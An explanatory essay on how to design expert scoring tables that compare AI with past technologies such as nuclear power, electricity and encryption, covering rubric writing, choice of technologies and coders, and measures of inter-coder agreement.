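# Agreement among experts who score AI and past technologies on shared attributes

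## Why experts score technologies on shared attributes, and why agreement matters

Forecasters often predict the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) by picking an earlier technology that resembles it and expecting AI to follow a similar course. In a more systematic version, several experts score AI and a list of past technologies on the same attributes, such as how cheaply people can copy each one or how fast it spread. Forecasters then give the most weight to the past technologies whose scores are closest to AI's.

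Those scores are judgements, so experts may disagree. If they do, the technologies that AI appears to resemble will depend on which experts the forecaster asked. Researchers in fields such as content analysis and psychology have the same problem when they turn people's readings of texts or patients into data. They aim for high inter-coder reliability, the degree to which people working independently give the same scores to the same things.

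### Analogies without a shared list

The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* lists 55 analogies for AI and describes what each one draws policymakers' attention to. Someone who compares AI to electricity will look for uses across every sector and for effects on inequality, while someone who compares it to nuclear weapons will look for proliferation and for races between states. According to the review, several analogies are always available for a new technology, and each supports a different story about how to regulate it.

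Most of these analogies are partly right. Electricity and AI both have uses in nearly every industry, but electrification required a new transmission network to each home, while AI services run over existing data networks. The Industrial Revolution is a closer parallel for job losses, since machines replaced many labourers, but it unfolded over generations.

The nuclear comparison is the most thoroughly examined. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works tend to cite the same similarities: both technologies could transform society, have civilian and military uses, grew out of scientific breakthroughs, and matter to the strategic position of states. They also tend to cite the same differences. AI is software while nuclear technology is physical, private companies lead AI development while governments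 led the early nuclear programmes, inspectors would find AI much harder to monitor, and there is no consensus about AI's dangers comparable to the one that followed Hiroshima. Hatz adds that the analogy is "not monolithic". Some works refer to the years between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first bomb test in 1945, others to the later arms control treaties, and others to the safety regulation of power plants. Two people who both choose "nuclear" can therefore be comparing AI with different things.

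Hatz still defends the analogy between AI and nuclear technology, arguing that many of its uses don't require the two to be closely alike. People can use it to borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn from policies that failed, and make ambitious proposals discussable. That seems a fair defence for someone designing policy, but it helps a forecaster little. To infer what will happen to AI from what happened to nuclear technology, a forecaster needs the two to be alike in whatever respects produced the outcome.

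A reference class is the set of past cases from which someone draws a prediction, and forecasters tend to argue about which class to use. The essay *Model Combination and Adjustment* describes this as "reference class tennis", in which each side insists that its own class is the proper one. It quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that "everyone who uses it seems to come up with a different reference class". The economist Robin Hanson replied that he never claimed there was one true analogy, and that forecasters should prefer categories that a substantial body of researchers has already found useful. The essay proposes using several reference classes and weighting each by its relevance. This is sensible, but forecasters can still disagree about the weights, such as how relevant electricity is to AI.

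Some evidence suggests that structuring this judgement helps. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to list analogies for eight conflict situations, rate how similar each was to the target, and match its outcome to the target's possible outcomes. An administrator then derived forecasts from their answers. These forecasts were right 46% of the time, compared with 32% for unaided experts, which was little better than chance. Accuracy rose to 60% among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, found that a whole reference class served private-equity investors better than a few familiar analogies, and that a similarity-based forecasting method predicted film revenues better than regression models.

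Neither study concerned technologies, and the difference matters because film forecasters can draw on many earlier films, while someone forecasting AI has perhaps a dozen or two comparable technologies, so scoring errors have less chance to cancel out. Nobody alive has direct experience of early electrification. In the procedure that Green and Armstrong tested, each expert also chose his or her own analogies, which a shared table does not allow.

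### The table of technologies and attributes

Each column in such a table is a technology, and each row is an attribute, a property scored for every technology. The people who fill in the table are called coders. They are usually experts, and each completes the whole table without consulting the others. They follow a rubric, which defines each attribute, describes each score level and gives examples. With five coders, each cell holds five scores, and the spread among them shows how much the coders differ about that technology on that attribute.

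A small real example comes from RAND, an American policy research organisation. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compared four technologies on four characteristics relevant to governing them:

| Attribute | Genetic engineering | Nuclear technology | Encryption | Internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poses risks to safety or security | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dual use (civilian and military) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
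| Hard for newcomers to develop | No | Yes | No | Decreasing over time |
| Physical assets that someone can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

One author filled in this table, so it contains no information about agreement, and a second reader could easily dispute some cells. For example, Vermeer enters "no" for genetic engineering under dual use, and explains in a footnote that he judged biotechnology policy as it stood at the time of the 1975 Asilomar Conference, where scientists agreed on safety rules for recombinant DNA research. A coder thinking of today's biotechnology might well write "yes".

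To get from a table to a forecast, an analyst measures how far each past technology lies from AI. *Case-based reasoning for rare events prediction on strategic sites* (2022) gives a typical recipe from another field. It describes each case by its attributes, computes the Euclidean distance between the new case and every old one (the square root of the summed squared differences in score), keeps the nearest cases, and averages their known outcomes, with weights that shrink as distance grows. Structured analogies work on the same principle. As *Déjà vu* (2019), a paper on forecasting from similar time series, describes them, a facilitator averages the outcomes of the analogous cases in proportion to their likeness to the target. In symbols, with yᵢ for the outcome of past case i and dᵢ for its distance from the new case, the forecast is

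ŷ = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ² / 2σ²).

The analyst chooses σ. A large value treats all past cases nearly alike, and a small one lets only the closest matter.

Suppose two coders add a column for AI to Vermeer's table, which doesn't have one. Both follow his prose for the first three rows and write "yes" in each, because he calls AI dual-use, describes the threshold of technology and expertise it demands as extremely high, and notes that some people view it as a catastrophic risk. They disagree about controllable physical assets. Coder A writes "yes", thinking of the advanced chips that AI developers need, which several researchers in Hatz's review treat as the counterpart of fissile material. Coder B writes "no", thinking of the trained model, a file that anyone who holds it can copy. Vermeer's text could support either answer, since he observes that the Internet and encryption both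 depend on hardware but scored the Internet "yes" on this row and encryption "no".

If "yes" counts as 1, "no" as 0 and "decreasing over time" as 0.5, and σ is 0.5, nuclear technology takes 89% of the total weight on Coder A's scores and encryption takes under 2%. On Coder B's scores, they take about 48% each. Vermeer finds some unequivocal successes in nuclear governance and calls the history of encryption governance a cautionary tale, so this one disputed cell would substantially change a forecast of whether governments will manage to control AI. A longer table would reduce the effect of any single cell, but it would also give coders more cells to disagree about.

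Whether AI looks historically familiar also depends on this cell. The historical feature space is the range and combinations of attribute scores found among past technologies. Coder A gives AI the same profile as nuclear technology, so AI falls inside that space. Coder B gives AI a profile (yes, yes, yes, no) that none of the four past technologies has, although each separate answer appears in at least one of them. This means little with only four technologies, because they can fill at most four of the sixteen combinations that four yes-or-no attributes allow. But the example shows why the definition has to cover combinations as well as ranges.

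Published claims about whether AI fits the historical pattern often differ because they rest on different attributes. *AI and the Economy* (2026) classes AI with the steam engine and electricity as a general-purpose technology because it applies across industries, keeps improving, and complements other innovations. *Remote Labor Index* (2025), which presents a benchmark of how much remote work AI can automate, says that AI "differs qualitatively from other automation technologies" because earlier ones, such as the electronic calculator, automated specific tasks, while AI developers aim at intelligence in general. Both could be right, since the first claim is about breadth of use and the second is about generality of skill. A table with a row for each attribute would make this clear to readers and let other people score them.

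### Attributes that look like facts

Some attributes, such as speed of adoption, can be measured. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) compares AI, the internet, personal computers and electricity on a common timeline and reports that 39 to 45 percent of adults were using generative AI at years five and six. Household internet access reached that share at year five, personal computer ownership at year 22, and electric service at year 26.

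These figures come from surveys and statistics, but they also depend on choices that a rubric would have to spell out. The years appear to be counted from the first usable product, which for AI the paper takes to be GPT-2, a language model released in February 2019. Counting from the breakthrough, which the paper dates to the image-recognition network AlexNet in November 2012, would put the same level of use at about year twelve. Counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would put it at year two or three. The figures also compare adults who use AI with households that have a connection or own a machine.

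Scores for speed can also depend on which region the adoption figures cover. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) compares AI with personal computing, the internet and mobile phones on four dimensions, including the tempo of diffusion. In a discussion of global adoption, it reports that personal computing took nearly two decades to reach 10% penetration, whereas the figure of around 40% at year 22 is for American households. Two careful coders, each consulting one of these papers, could give the personal computer quite different scores for speed without either making a mistake.

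### Reliability and validity

Agreement among coders is valuable, but coders can agree on wrong scores. Reliability concerns whether different coders produce the same scores, while validity concerns whether the scores describe what they are meant to describe and whether the conclusions an analyst draws from them hold.

In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide to measuring agreement in a text-coding program, Krippendorff divides reliability into three kinds, from weakest to strongest. Stability means that a coder gives the same scores on a second occasion. Replicability, the kind at issue here, means that coders who work independently from the same written instructions reach the same scores. Accuracy means that the scores match a trusted standard, which Krippendorff notes is rarely available. A partial standard sometimes exists for past technologies, since a historian can check an adoption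 curve or count the states that acquired a weapon. None exists yet for AI's eventual effects, so replicability is the test that an analyst can apply to both.

Experts can agree because they share assumptions rather than knowledge, so close agreement doesn't guarantee accurate scores. Nuclear proliferation is a plausible example. Vermeer recounts that American policymakers in the 1960s expected nuclear weapons to spread rapidly, and President Kennedy said that 15, 20 or 25 nations might have them by the 1970s. Only ten states have ever acquired them. A panel of experts scoring "ease of proliferation" in 1962 might well have agreed closely on a high number, and their scores would have looked very reliable.

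If two coders answer the same question about the same technology and one scores it 1 while the other scores it 5, at least one of them is wrong, and an analyst who has only their scores cannot tell which. This is why Krippendorff holds that unreliable data reduce the chance of reaching valid conclusions. Coders who disagree may also be answering different questions, as Coders A and B were. Each may then be right about the question they answered, but the table still cannot be used as it stands.

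### Agreement and consistency

Coders can also differ in a much less harmful way, when one scores every technology higher than the other does by the same amount. In an invented example, Coder A scores four past technologies from 1 to 5 on ease of copying, and gives nuclear power 1, electricity 2, the internet 3 and encryption software 4. Coder B gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The two disagree on every score, but they rank the technologies identically and put the same distances between them. This constant difference lowers some reliability statistics but not others, so an analyst has to decide whether it matters before choosing one.

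A consistent difference between two experts' scores often does not matter for a forecast based on distances. If expert B adds a point to every technology's score, including AI's, the gap between AI and each past technology stays the same, and so does the forecast.

Having different people score different technologies can seriously distort the comparison. Suppose a historian scores the past technologies, and a machine-learning researcher scores only AI and gives it a 5. The historian, who scores more strictly, would have given AI a 4, the same as encryption software. The combined table would show AI above every past technology, and a reader would wrongly conclude that it lies outside the historical range, when the difference comes only from the researcher's more lenient scoring. Dividing the work this way is tempting because few people are expert in both electrification and neural networks.

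Anyone who wants to compare AI with past technologies in this way therefore needs to know how reliable the table is as a whole. They also need to know whether coders agree less about AI than about the steam engine or the internet. A good overall figure could hide low agreement about AI, since one column among twenty has little influence on an average. If coders do agree less about AI, this may mean that AI has no close precedent, or it may have a more ordinary cause, such as a vague rubric. A forecaster would then need to work out which explanation is right and what to do with the disputed scores.

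## Choosing the technologies and writing the rubric

Before scoring starts, the designer of the exercise must decide which past technologies to include, what exactly coders will score, as of which year, on which attributes, and on what scale. Poor decisions can lead coders who hold the same beliefs to give different scores. They can also change which technologies AI appears to resemble, even when all the coders agree.

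### Which past technologies to include

Comparing AI only with famous successes, such as the steam engine, electricity and the internet, is the obvious choice, but it largely settles the forecast before anyone scores anything. The distance-weighted forecast in the previous section is an average of past outcomes, so it always lies between the lowest and the highest of them. If every technology on the list transformed the economy, the formula will predict that AI will do the same, whatever scores the coders give.

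A list that can produce either answer also needs technologies that disappointed their backers, such as passenger airships and supersonic airliners, and ones that found only a modest use, such as the pager. A designer who picks these from memory will tend to pick the notorious ones. It is safer to use a rule that doesn't depend on how the technologies turned out, such as drawing at random from several decades of a magazine's annual lists of promising inventions. The people who compiled those lists didn't yet know which inventions would succeed, and the random draw keeps the designer from dropping cases that don't fit.

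If overlapping technologies such as electricity, electric lighting and the electric motor each have a column, the history of electrification counts three times in the average.

Research on how people perceive risk offers a much broader list. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues published *How Safe is Safe Enough?*, in which members of the Oregon League of Women Voters and their husbands rated thirty activities and technologies. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the study with the same thirty items and a more varied group of Americans. The list includes nuclear power, commercial aviation, vaccinations, bicycles, power mowers and food colouring, as well as some items that aren't technologies, such as swimming and police work.

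Dull items are useful because they show what an ordinary score looks like. Without them, coders may reserve the low end of a scale for things that are only slightly less remarkable than AI. The mix of technologies also affects agreement statistics, because coders can more easily agree on how nuclear power differs from a bicycle than on how two similar machines differ. The list suited a study of risk, but someone forecasting AI shouldn't adopt it unchanged, because swimming has no adoption curve and none of the thirty items is a technology that people tried and abandoned.

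### What coders are scoring, and as of when

"AI" could mean a trained model, a product built on it, the data centres that run it, or the whole industry. "Electricity" is just as vague. If one column covers a single product and another covers a century of power stations, wiring and appliances, the scores will differ for reasons unrelated to how similar the technologies are. Each column therefore needs a short description of what it covers, and all the descriptions should have about the same level of detail.

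Fischhoff's list set some of these boundaries by listing commercial aviation separately from private flying, and motorcycles separately from other motor vehicles. The researchers set others in the instructions. Fox-Glassman and Weber, following the original wording, told people judging overall risk that the risks of electricity include electrocution and the risks to the miners who produce the coal. Without that explanation, one person might count the miners and another leave them out. A rubric for AI needs a similar explanation of whether to count chip factories, power supplies and the people who label training data.

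Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein report in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that splitting nuclear power into parts such as uranium mining, waste transport and reactor accidents made little difference to how the attributes varied together across many hazards. This doesn't show whether people agree more closely about uranium mining than about nuclear power, but it does suggest that a designer can begin with fairly broadly defined technologies and split one only if coders turn out to be thinking of different parts of it.

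The year matters because technologies and opinions of them change. Between the 1978 study and the 2013 ratings that Fox-Glassman and Weber collected, the rating for general aviation moved 2.0 points towards the catastrophic end of a seven-point scale, while the rating for spray cans moved 1.26 points the other way. Raters in 2013 also saw the average item as older and better understood. Some of this may reflect differences between the raters, since the League of Women Voters was a more uniform group than the online sample. Even so, two coders are in effect scoring different technologies if one scores the internet as it is today and the other scores it as it was in 1995.

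The date also limits which attributes coders can score. *Gene drives as a new quality in GMO releases*, which compares a new genetic technique with earlier genetically modified organisms, points out that early in an innovation people usually know the outlines of the technology but have only a vague idea of its applications and the systems it will affect. Coders who score AI at an early stage, or a past technology as of an early year, therefore have a better basis for scoring attributes of the technology itself, such as what it takes to make it, than attributes of its eventual uses.

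### Thirty technologies on nine scales

After judging overall risk or benefit, the people in Fischhoff's study rated each of the thirty items on nine characteristics of its risk, using seven-point scales labelled only at the ends. The table gives the scales and three technologies' mean scores from Fox-Glassman and Weber, who analysed answers from 75 people. The last column gives Kendall's coefficient of concordance, W, which is 0 when people's rankings of the thirty items show no overall agreement and 1 when they are identical.

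| Characteristic of the risk | 1 means | 7 means | Nuclear power | Electric power | X-rays | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | Voluntary | Involuntary | 5.08 | 4.24 | 3.86 | 0.31 |
| Delay | Immediate | Delayed | 4.39 | 3.62 | 5.74 | 0.42 |
| Knowledge among those exposed | Known precisely | Not known | 3.59 | 3.23 | 3.89 | 0.31 |
| Scientific knowledge | Known precisely | Not known | 2.47 | 2.26 | 2.32 | 0.76 |
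| Personal control | Uncontrollable | Controllable | 2.19 | 4.08 | 3.52 | 0.24 |
| Newness | New | Old | 3.73 | 5.37 | 4.90 | 0.26 |
| Number killed at once | Chronic (one at a time) | Catastrophic (large numbers) | 5.97 | 3.65 | 2.01 | 0.32 |
| Dread | Common | Dread | 5.28 | 2.56 | 2.49 | 0.28 |
| Severity | Certain not to be fatal | Certain to be fatal | 5.71 | 3.97 | 3.19 | 0.37 |

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein had earlier given the nine scales to both experts and lay people. *Rating the Risks* (1979) compared the experts with three lay groups: students, League of Women Voters members, and members of a community club. The mean ratings of all four groups were quite similar. Nuclear power scored at or near the extreme on every undesirable characteristic. Its profile contrasted sharply with those of ordinary electric power and X-rays, even though nuclear power also generates electricity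 and involves radiation.

In the 2013 ratings, nuclear power is still the most extreme of the thirty items on five of the nine scales (voluntariness, control, newness, dread and severity). It is just behind commercial aviation on the catastrophic scale, and nearer the middle on delay and the two knowledge scales. A technology can therefore be an outlier in such a table for reasons unrelated to how much coders disagree about it.

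Similar group means don't show that individuals agree. If three experts score a technology 1, 4 and 7 and three students score it 3, 4 and 5, both groups average 4, but the experts hardly agree. In the 1978 study, the W values were mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. In 2013 they were between 0.24 and 0.42 on eight of the nine scales, which Fox-Glassman and Weber attribute at least partly to their more diverse sample. The exception was scientific knowledge, at 0.76, and they suggest that people now agree more about which risks science understands best. That figure is surprising, though, because the items' mean scores barely differ on this scale (a standard deviation of 0.34, against 0.78 to 1.32 on the others), and people usually agree less on a ranking when the items differ so little.

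The most useful result for a designer is that the groups differed when rating overall risk. Experts rated nuclear power, police work and mountain climbing as much less risky than the lay groups did, and electric power, surgery, swimming and X-rays as more risky. The lay groups also differed among themselves. Students and League members ranked nuclear power first, while the club members ranked it eighth. The experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with estimated annual deaths, compared with 0.50 to 0.62 for the lay groups.

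The researchers asked people to consider the risk of dying, but didn't specify whether to judge a typical year or a disastrous one. When they asked lay people about deaths in a disastrous year, almost 40 percent expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000. Slovic and colleagues conclude that some conflicts over risk may arise because experts and lay people define it differently. Coders could likewise interpret a row labelled "danger" differently in a table about AI. Separate rows for deaths in an ordinary year and deaths in the worst plausible year would let coders who agree about the facts give the same scores.

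Copying the nine scales unchanged would cause some problems. High scores mean a worse risk on most scales but a better one on personal control and newness, so an inattentive coder could easily reverse an answer. The midpoint of the voluntariness scale is also ambiguous. The researchers told people to choose a score near the centre if some risks of an activity were voluntary and others were not, so a 4 might mean that everyone's exposure is partly voluntary, or that half the people chose it and half had no say. AI would often score near the midpoint, because some people choose to use it while others encounter it in decisions made by an employer or a government.

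Fox-Glassman and Weber had people rate all thirty items on one characteristic before moving to the next. This procedure is worth keeping because it helps raters apply each scale consistently. They also varied the order of the items and found that it made no difference. The whole task, including 270 ratings on the nine scales, took about 90 minutes. An expert who has to check facts and write down reasons will need much longer for each score, which is one reason to keep the table small.

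### Which attributes to score

Many attributes could go in the rubric. *Factors Hypothesized as Important in Understanding Risk*, an appendix to a report from the American National Academies, lists 40 characteristics of hazards collected from seven earlier works. Many are closely related, such as "avoidability", "preventable" and "ease of escape from harm", or "number of people affected" and "size of the population at risk".

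Related attributes can distort the comparison because each row adds its own squared difference to the distance between two technologies. If two rows measure nearly the same thing, it counts twice. In the 2013 ratings, voluntariness and controllability had a correlation of −0.80, so people tended to see involuntary risks as ones they couldn't control. Newness and knowledge among those exposed had an even stronger correlation, at −0.86. Slovic and colleagues used factor analysis, a method for replacing many correlated measures with a few underlying ones, and found that two factors captured most of the pattern. One reflects how much dread a risk evokes and the other how well people understand it. A designer with too few technologies for a factor analysis can still drop or merge rows that plainly overlap.

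Leaving out an attribute can change the answer just as much. On the 2013 mean scores, the nearest item to nuclear power by Euclidean distance is pesticides (3.6), followed by commercial aviation (3.7). Electric power is sixth (4.9). If an analyst removes the three scales for catastrophe, dread and severity, pesticides stay first, but vaccinations rise from ninth to second and commercial aviation drops out of the nearest ten. The ratings are unchanged, but the comparison no longer includes the attributes on which nuclear power and commercial aviation are alike.

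Whether the table should include potential for catastrophe depends on what the forecaster wants to predict. It probably matters a great deal for whether governments will regulate a technology strictly, and less for how quickly offices will adopt it. The designer should therefore be able to explain in a sentence how each attribute could affect the outcome. This also guards against choosing attributes to support a preferred conclusion. Someone who believes AI is unprecedented could include rows such as "holds conversations" and "writes computer code", and AI would then differ from every earlier technology simply because of the rows chosen.

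Asking experts directly how similar AI is to each past technology might be simpler than having them score attributes, but it could give different results. Slovic and colleagues describe a study by Johnson and Tversky that tried both methods on 18 hazards. Similarity judged directly was in most cases quite different from similarity calculated from the attributes. People thought homicide resembled war and terrorism, although its scores on the risk characteristics were very different. In other research, people judged nuclear power and ordinary electric power to be quite similar, perhaps because both generate electricity. Direct judgements don't limit people to the researcher's list of attributes. But an expert may focus on a resemblance that is irrelevant to the forecast, and nobody can tell from a single number which resemblance the expert used.

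Existing comparisons of AI with past technologies are a good source of candidate rows, such as the differences between AI and nuclear technology that Hatz collected. Without a rubric, Vermeer had to enter "decreasing over time" in a yes-or-no row of his four-row table, because the answer for the internet depended on the year. His table can't show whether experts would agree about AI, because he scored it alone and left AI out. The survey-based adoption figures in *AI and the Two Margins of Work* can't show this either.

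### Impressions and measured quantities

Fischhoff's nine scales record impressions, since each person decided what counts as a 3 or a 5. An alternative is to tie the levels to quantities that someone could in principle count. In *The nature of technological hazard*, Hohenemser, Kates and Slovic (1983) did this by describing technological hazards using quantitative physical, biological and social descriptors. They constructed a profile for each hazard, which they called its "hazardousness". In pilot experiments, lay people understood the profile, and it seemed to capture a large part of what worried them. This is encouraging evidence of validity, but establishing reliability would require several people to construct the profiles separately and compare them.

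Robert Kates, a geographer, later summarised the results in *Managing Technological Hazards*. His group had identified five marks of extremely hazardous technologies, each with an example:

- people designed them to kill living things (chemical pesticides)
- they contain materials that stay potent for a long time and whose harm appears late (asbestos)
- they can cause catastrophes (jumbo jets)
- they cause harm persistently and almost everywhere (motor vehicles)
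- they could do damage on a global scale that nobody had yet quantified (acid rain).

The last of these shows the limits of a scheme built on quantities. The researchers had to include a kind of harm that they suspected but couldn't measure, and several of the most disputed claims about AI concern harms of that kind.

In *Strengthening disaster preparedness and health security in Niger state, Nigeria*, participants scored the likelihood of each hazard from 1, "very unlikely", to 5, "very likely", and its impact from "negligible" to "catastrophic". Two participants who both expected a serious flood about once in 15 years could reasonably give it different likelihood scores. The scales in *National Health-Oriented Hazard Assessment in Iran* leave less room for such differences because they define scores by time spans and counts. A hazard likely to occur in the next 10 to 19 years scores 3 for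 probability, and one that occurred two or three times in the last 20 years scores 3 for frequency.

A rubric with numeric thresholds can still be ambiguous. The Iranian scale for magnitude combines deaths, injuries, property damage, homelessness and disruption to health services in each level. An event that killed seven people and caused $100,000 of damage would score 4 based on deaths but 2 based on damage, so two careful coders who agreed on the facts could give scores two points apart. The designer could avoid this by giving each quantity its own row, or by telling coders to use the highest level that any one quantity reaches.

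Using measured scales can also lead designers to score what is easy to count. It is easier to establish how many people use a technology each week than how much they rely on it, but their reliance may matter more for a forecast about jobs. When there is no good data on the quantity of interest, it is usually better to define the levels in terms of that quantity anyway and let coders estimate it. Two experts who call copying a technology "fairly easy" and "quite hard" may have the same cost in mind, but if they estimate that copying it costs 5% and 20% of developing it, they have a specific disagreement that someone could investigate.

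### A full entry for ease of copying

The rubric entry below covers the attribute "ease of copying once developed". Coders could easily interpret this attribute in several ways, so most of the entry explains what they should count.

| Part of the entry | Text for coders |
|---|---|
| Question | What would a competent organisation have to spend to make one working copy of the object, as a share of what its developer spent to create it? |
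| Object | The version named at the top of the column, in working order. For AI, this is the file containing the trained model, not the chips that run it or the company's service. |
| Date | Use the costs and methods of the second year after people outside the developing organisation first used the object. |
| Assumptions | The copier has one complete specimen and all published documents. Count any special plant it must build and any tests the copy needs. Leave out standard equipment in the industry, legal penalties, and the cost of running the copy. |
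| Level 1 | More than 50%: copying costs about as much as developing. Example: a particle collider, since a second laboratory with full plans must still dig a tunnel and build the magnets. |
| Level 2 | Between 10% and 50%. Example: an antibody medicine, since a rival must develop its own cells to produce it and test the result on patients. |
| Level 3 | Between 1% and 10%. Example: a pocket radio, since a rival can take one apart and buy standard parts, but must pay for moulds and an assembly line. |
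| Level 4 | Between 0.1% and 1%. Example: a simple drug in tablet form, since a chemist can identify the compound and needs only limited tests of the copy. |
| Level 5 | Less than 0.1%: copying costs almost nothing. Example: a spreadsheet program, since anyone with the file can duplicate it. |
| Cannot be scored | Choose this if the object has no separate copies, or if you can't place the cost within two neighbouring levels. State which reason applies. Never use level 3 to mean "don't know". |

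The thresholds are a choice, and the examples are plausible placements that a designer would need to check against actual costs. Most levels span a factor of ten because copying costs differ widely between technologies. With levels that wide, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two will rarely move a score by more than one level. The examples should be technologies that have no column in the table, because coders who found electricity or encryption in the rubric could just look up the score.

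The "cannot be scored" option separates ignorance from moderate scores. Without it, a coder who knows nothing about the cost of copying an early transistor would probably choose 3, and the analyst would count this as agreement with a coder who has studied the question and believes 3 is correct. Use of the option is also informative, because coders may choose it more often for AI than for older technologies. The reasons they give will show whether they lacked evidence or thought the question made no sense.

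Now suppose the designer had written only: "How easy is this technology to copy? 1 = very hard, 5 = very easy." Five coders might interpret the question for AI as follows, in an invented but realistic case:

| Coder | What the coder takes "copying AI" to mean | Score with the vague question | Score with the full entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Duplicating the file that holds a trained model | 5 | 5 |
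| B | Downloading a model that its developer has published | 5 | 5 |
| C | Training a new model on another model's answers | 4 | 5 |
| D | Buying enough chips to offer the same service | 3 | 5 |
| E | Building an equally good model from nothing | 2 | 5 |

The coders could agree on what each of these things costs and still give AI scores that differ by three points. For encryption software, all five would probably answer 5 to the vague question, because someone who has the program needs little else. For a nuclear weapon, they would probably all answer 1, because even a state with a complete design must produce the uranium or plutonium. An analyst would then find far more disagreement about AI than about the two past technologies, and might take this as a sign that AI has no precedent, even though a badly written question caused the disagreement.

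The vague question about copying would also divide coders on the telephone, because a handset is cheap to copy but a telephone network is not. The designer can therefore test a draft question on old, well-documented technologies. If it could have two answers for any of them, it needs rewriting before anyone applies it to AI.

Coders agree on the full entry partly because it assumes away a real dispute. The entry assumes that the copier already has a complete specimen, but some AI developers publish their models and others guard them closely. To predict how quickly rivals will catch up with the leading company, a forecaster needs to know what Coder E was thinking about. Assessing the risk of theft requires knowing how hard it is to obtain the file. Each of these should have its own row, with its own object, date and levels. Experts may well disagree about those rows even with a careful rubric,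 but they would then be disagreeing about AI and not about the meaning of "copy".

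## Choosing and preparing the coders

Few people know both AI and the history of electricity or nuclear weapons, so a coder who fills in the whole table will probably score some technologies from expertise and others from general reputation.

Coders' uneven knowledge of the technologies can bias the comparison in either direction. Machine-learning researchers who all learned the same short account of electrification may give it nearly identical scores, which would make their disagreement about AI look unusually large. If they know almost nothing about electrification, they may guess, and the scatter in their scores would hide any extra disagreement about AI. Historians have the opposite problem, since many of them know AI mainly from the news.

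A coder's expertise also varies from one attribute to another. An engineer who knows what it costs to copy a trained model may know little about how quickly hospitals adopt new software. A panel therefore needs both people who understand particular technologies and people who understand the attributes, such as economists who study how technologies spread.

### Recruiting experts

The Database of Religious History is an online project in which scholars answer standard questions about past religions. Slingerland, Monroe and Muthukrishna (2023), in *The Database of Religious History (DRH)*, say that experts should normally be at least advanced graduate students in a relevant university department. One of more than thirty editors approves each contributor and reviews the finished entry.

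Finding such people has been slow, because many historians distrust attempts to turn their knowledge into numbers and contributing does little for their careers. The founders collected the first two entries in person. The project now pays some contributors and gives each entry a permanent identifier so that scholars can cite it. It had 1,000 entries by February 2023, about a decade after it began. Slingerland and colleagues acknowledge that its coverage in many ways reflects the expertise of the founding director and early staff.

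A panel on AI recruited through friends would have the same weakness, and a call for volunteers could attract people with strong opinions about whether AI is unprecedented. A safer method is to define the eligible pool in advance, such as everyone who has published on the topic in certain journals, invite people from it at random, and pay them. The designer should also record who declined.

Disagreement can be measured more precisely with more coders. If scores follow a bell curve, the standard deviation of the scores in a single cell is uncertain by roughly a third with five coders and roughly a quarter with ten. Averaging over many attributes helps, but a panel of two or three gives little information about any one cell.

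### Three ways to divide the scoring

Suppose the table has twenty technologies and twelve attributes, each score takes five minutes, and each specialist's field includes three of the technologies.

| Design | Scores per coder | Time | Main problem when comparing AI with the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every coder scores everything | 240 | 20 hours | Coders know some technologies much better than others |
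| Specialists score only their own field | 36 | 3 hours | Differences between technologies are mixed up with differences between groups of coders |
| Specialists also score AI and four shared past technologies | Up to 96 | Up to 8 hours | A few shared technologies give only a rough estimate of how the groups differ |

The comparison is cleanest when every coder scores both AI and all the past technologies. Coders will still know more about some technologies than others, but a panel of historians and AI researchers can help show how this affects agreement. If both groups disagree more among themselves about AI than about past technologies, ignorance is an unlikely explanation, because the two groups lack knowledge of different things. If only the historians disagree more about AI, they may not know enough about it.

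A short fact sheet on each technology would reduce the gaps in coders' knowledge, but coders who read the same sheet will agree partly because they read it. A thorough sheet on electricity and a thin one on AI would also create a difference in agreement unrelated to the technologies. The sheets should therefore have the same headings and similar lengths, and contain no suggested scores.

When specialists score only their own field, every score comes from someone who knows the subject, but the earlier problem of the strict historian and the lenient researcher returns, and the analyst can't correct for it. Suppose each score is a sum

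x = t + c + e,

where t is the technology's level on the attribute, c is the coder's leniency and e is a random error. If AI researchers score only AI, the analyst could raise AI's t by one point, lower every researcher's c by one point, and leave all the scores exactly as they were. No statistical method can tell from the scores alone which version is right.

This design also makes it hard to compare the spread of scores across technologies. Three nuclear historians who trained in the same department might agree closely, while three AI researchers from rival schools of thought might not. The table would then show more disagreement about AI, but the choice of coders could be the cause.

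Having both groups of coders score some of the same technologies helps with both problems. If AI researchers score four past technologies 0.8 points higher on average than historians do, the analyst has reason to suspect that leniency explains part of AI's high score, and can try to correct for how each group uses the scale. The estimate of the gap may be imprecise, though. If the gap varies across technologies with a standard deviation of one point, the standard error is 0.5 with four shared technologies and 0.25 with sixteen. The correction also assumes that coders are as lenient about their own field as they are about the shared technologies.

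The overlapping design is probably the best compromise when experts have little time, provided that AI is one of the shared columns. The same coders then score AI and the four shared past technologies, so the analyst can compare their disagreement about AI with their disagreement about the past technologies. The analyst uses the specialists' other scores only to place the remaining technologies on the attributes.

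### How two historical databases handle disagreement

The Database of Religious History mostly has specialists score the subjects they study, and it keeps conflicting entries side by side. A search for "Paul" returns five entries on the early Jesus movement associated with the apostle, each with a slightly different name, map and date range. Analysts can see where scholars differ and decide how to weight their answers. But they also have to decide whether the scholars were describing the same thing, which is harder when each sets the boundaries of their own entry. A technology table avoids this problem by fixing what each column covers.

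Seshat, a databank of past societies, relies more on generalists. According to Seshat's *How we work*, trained research assistants first enter codes from published scholarship. Experts then review the codes, and a board of senior project members checks them. The project says it records disagreements so analysts can run calculations under each interpretation.

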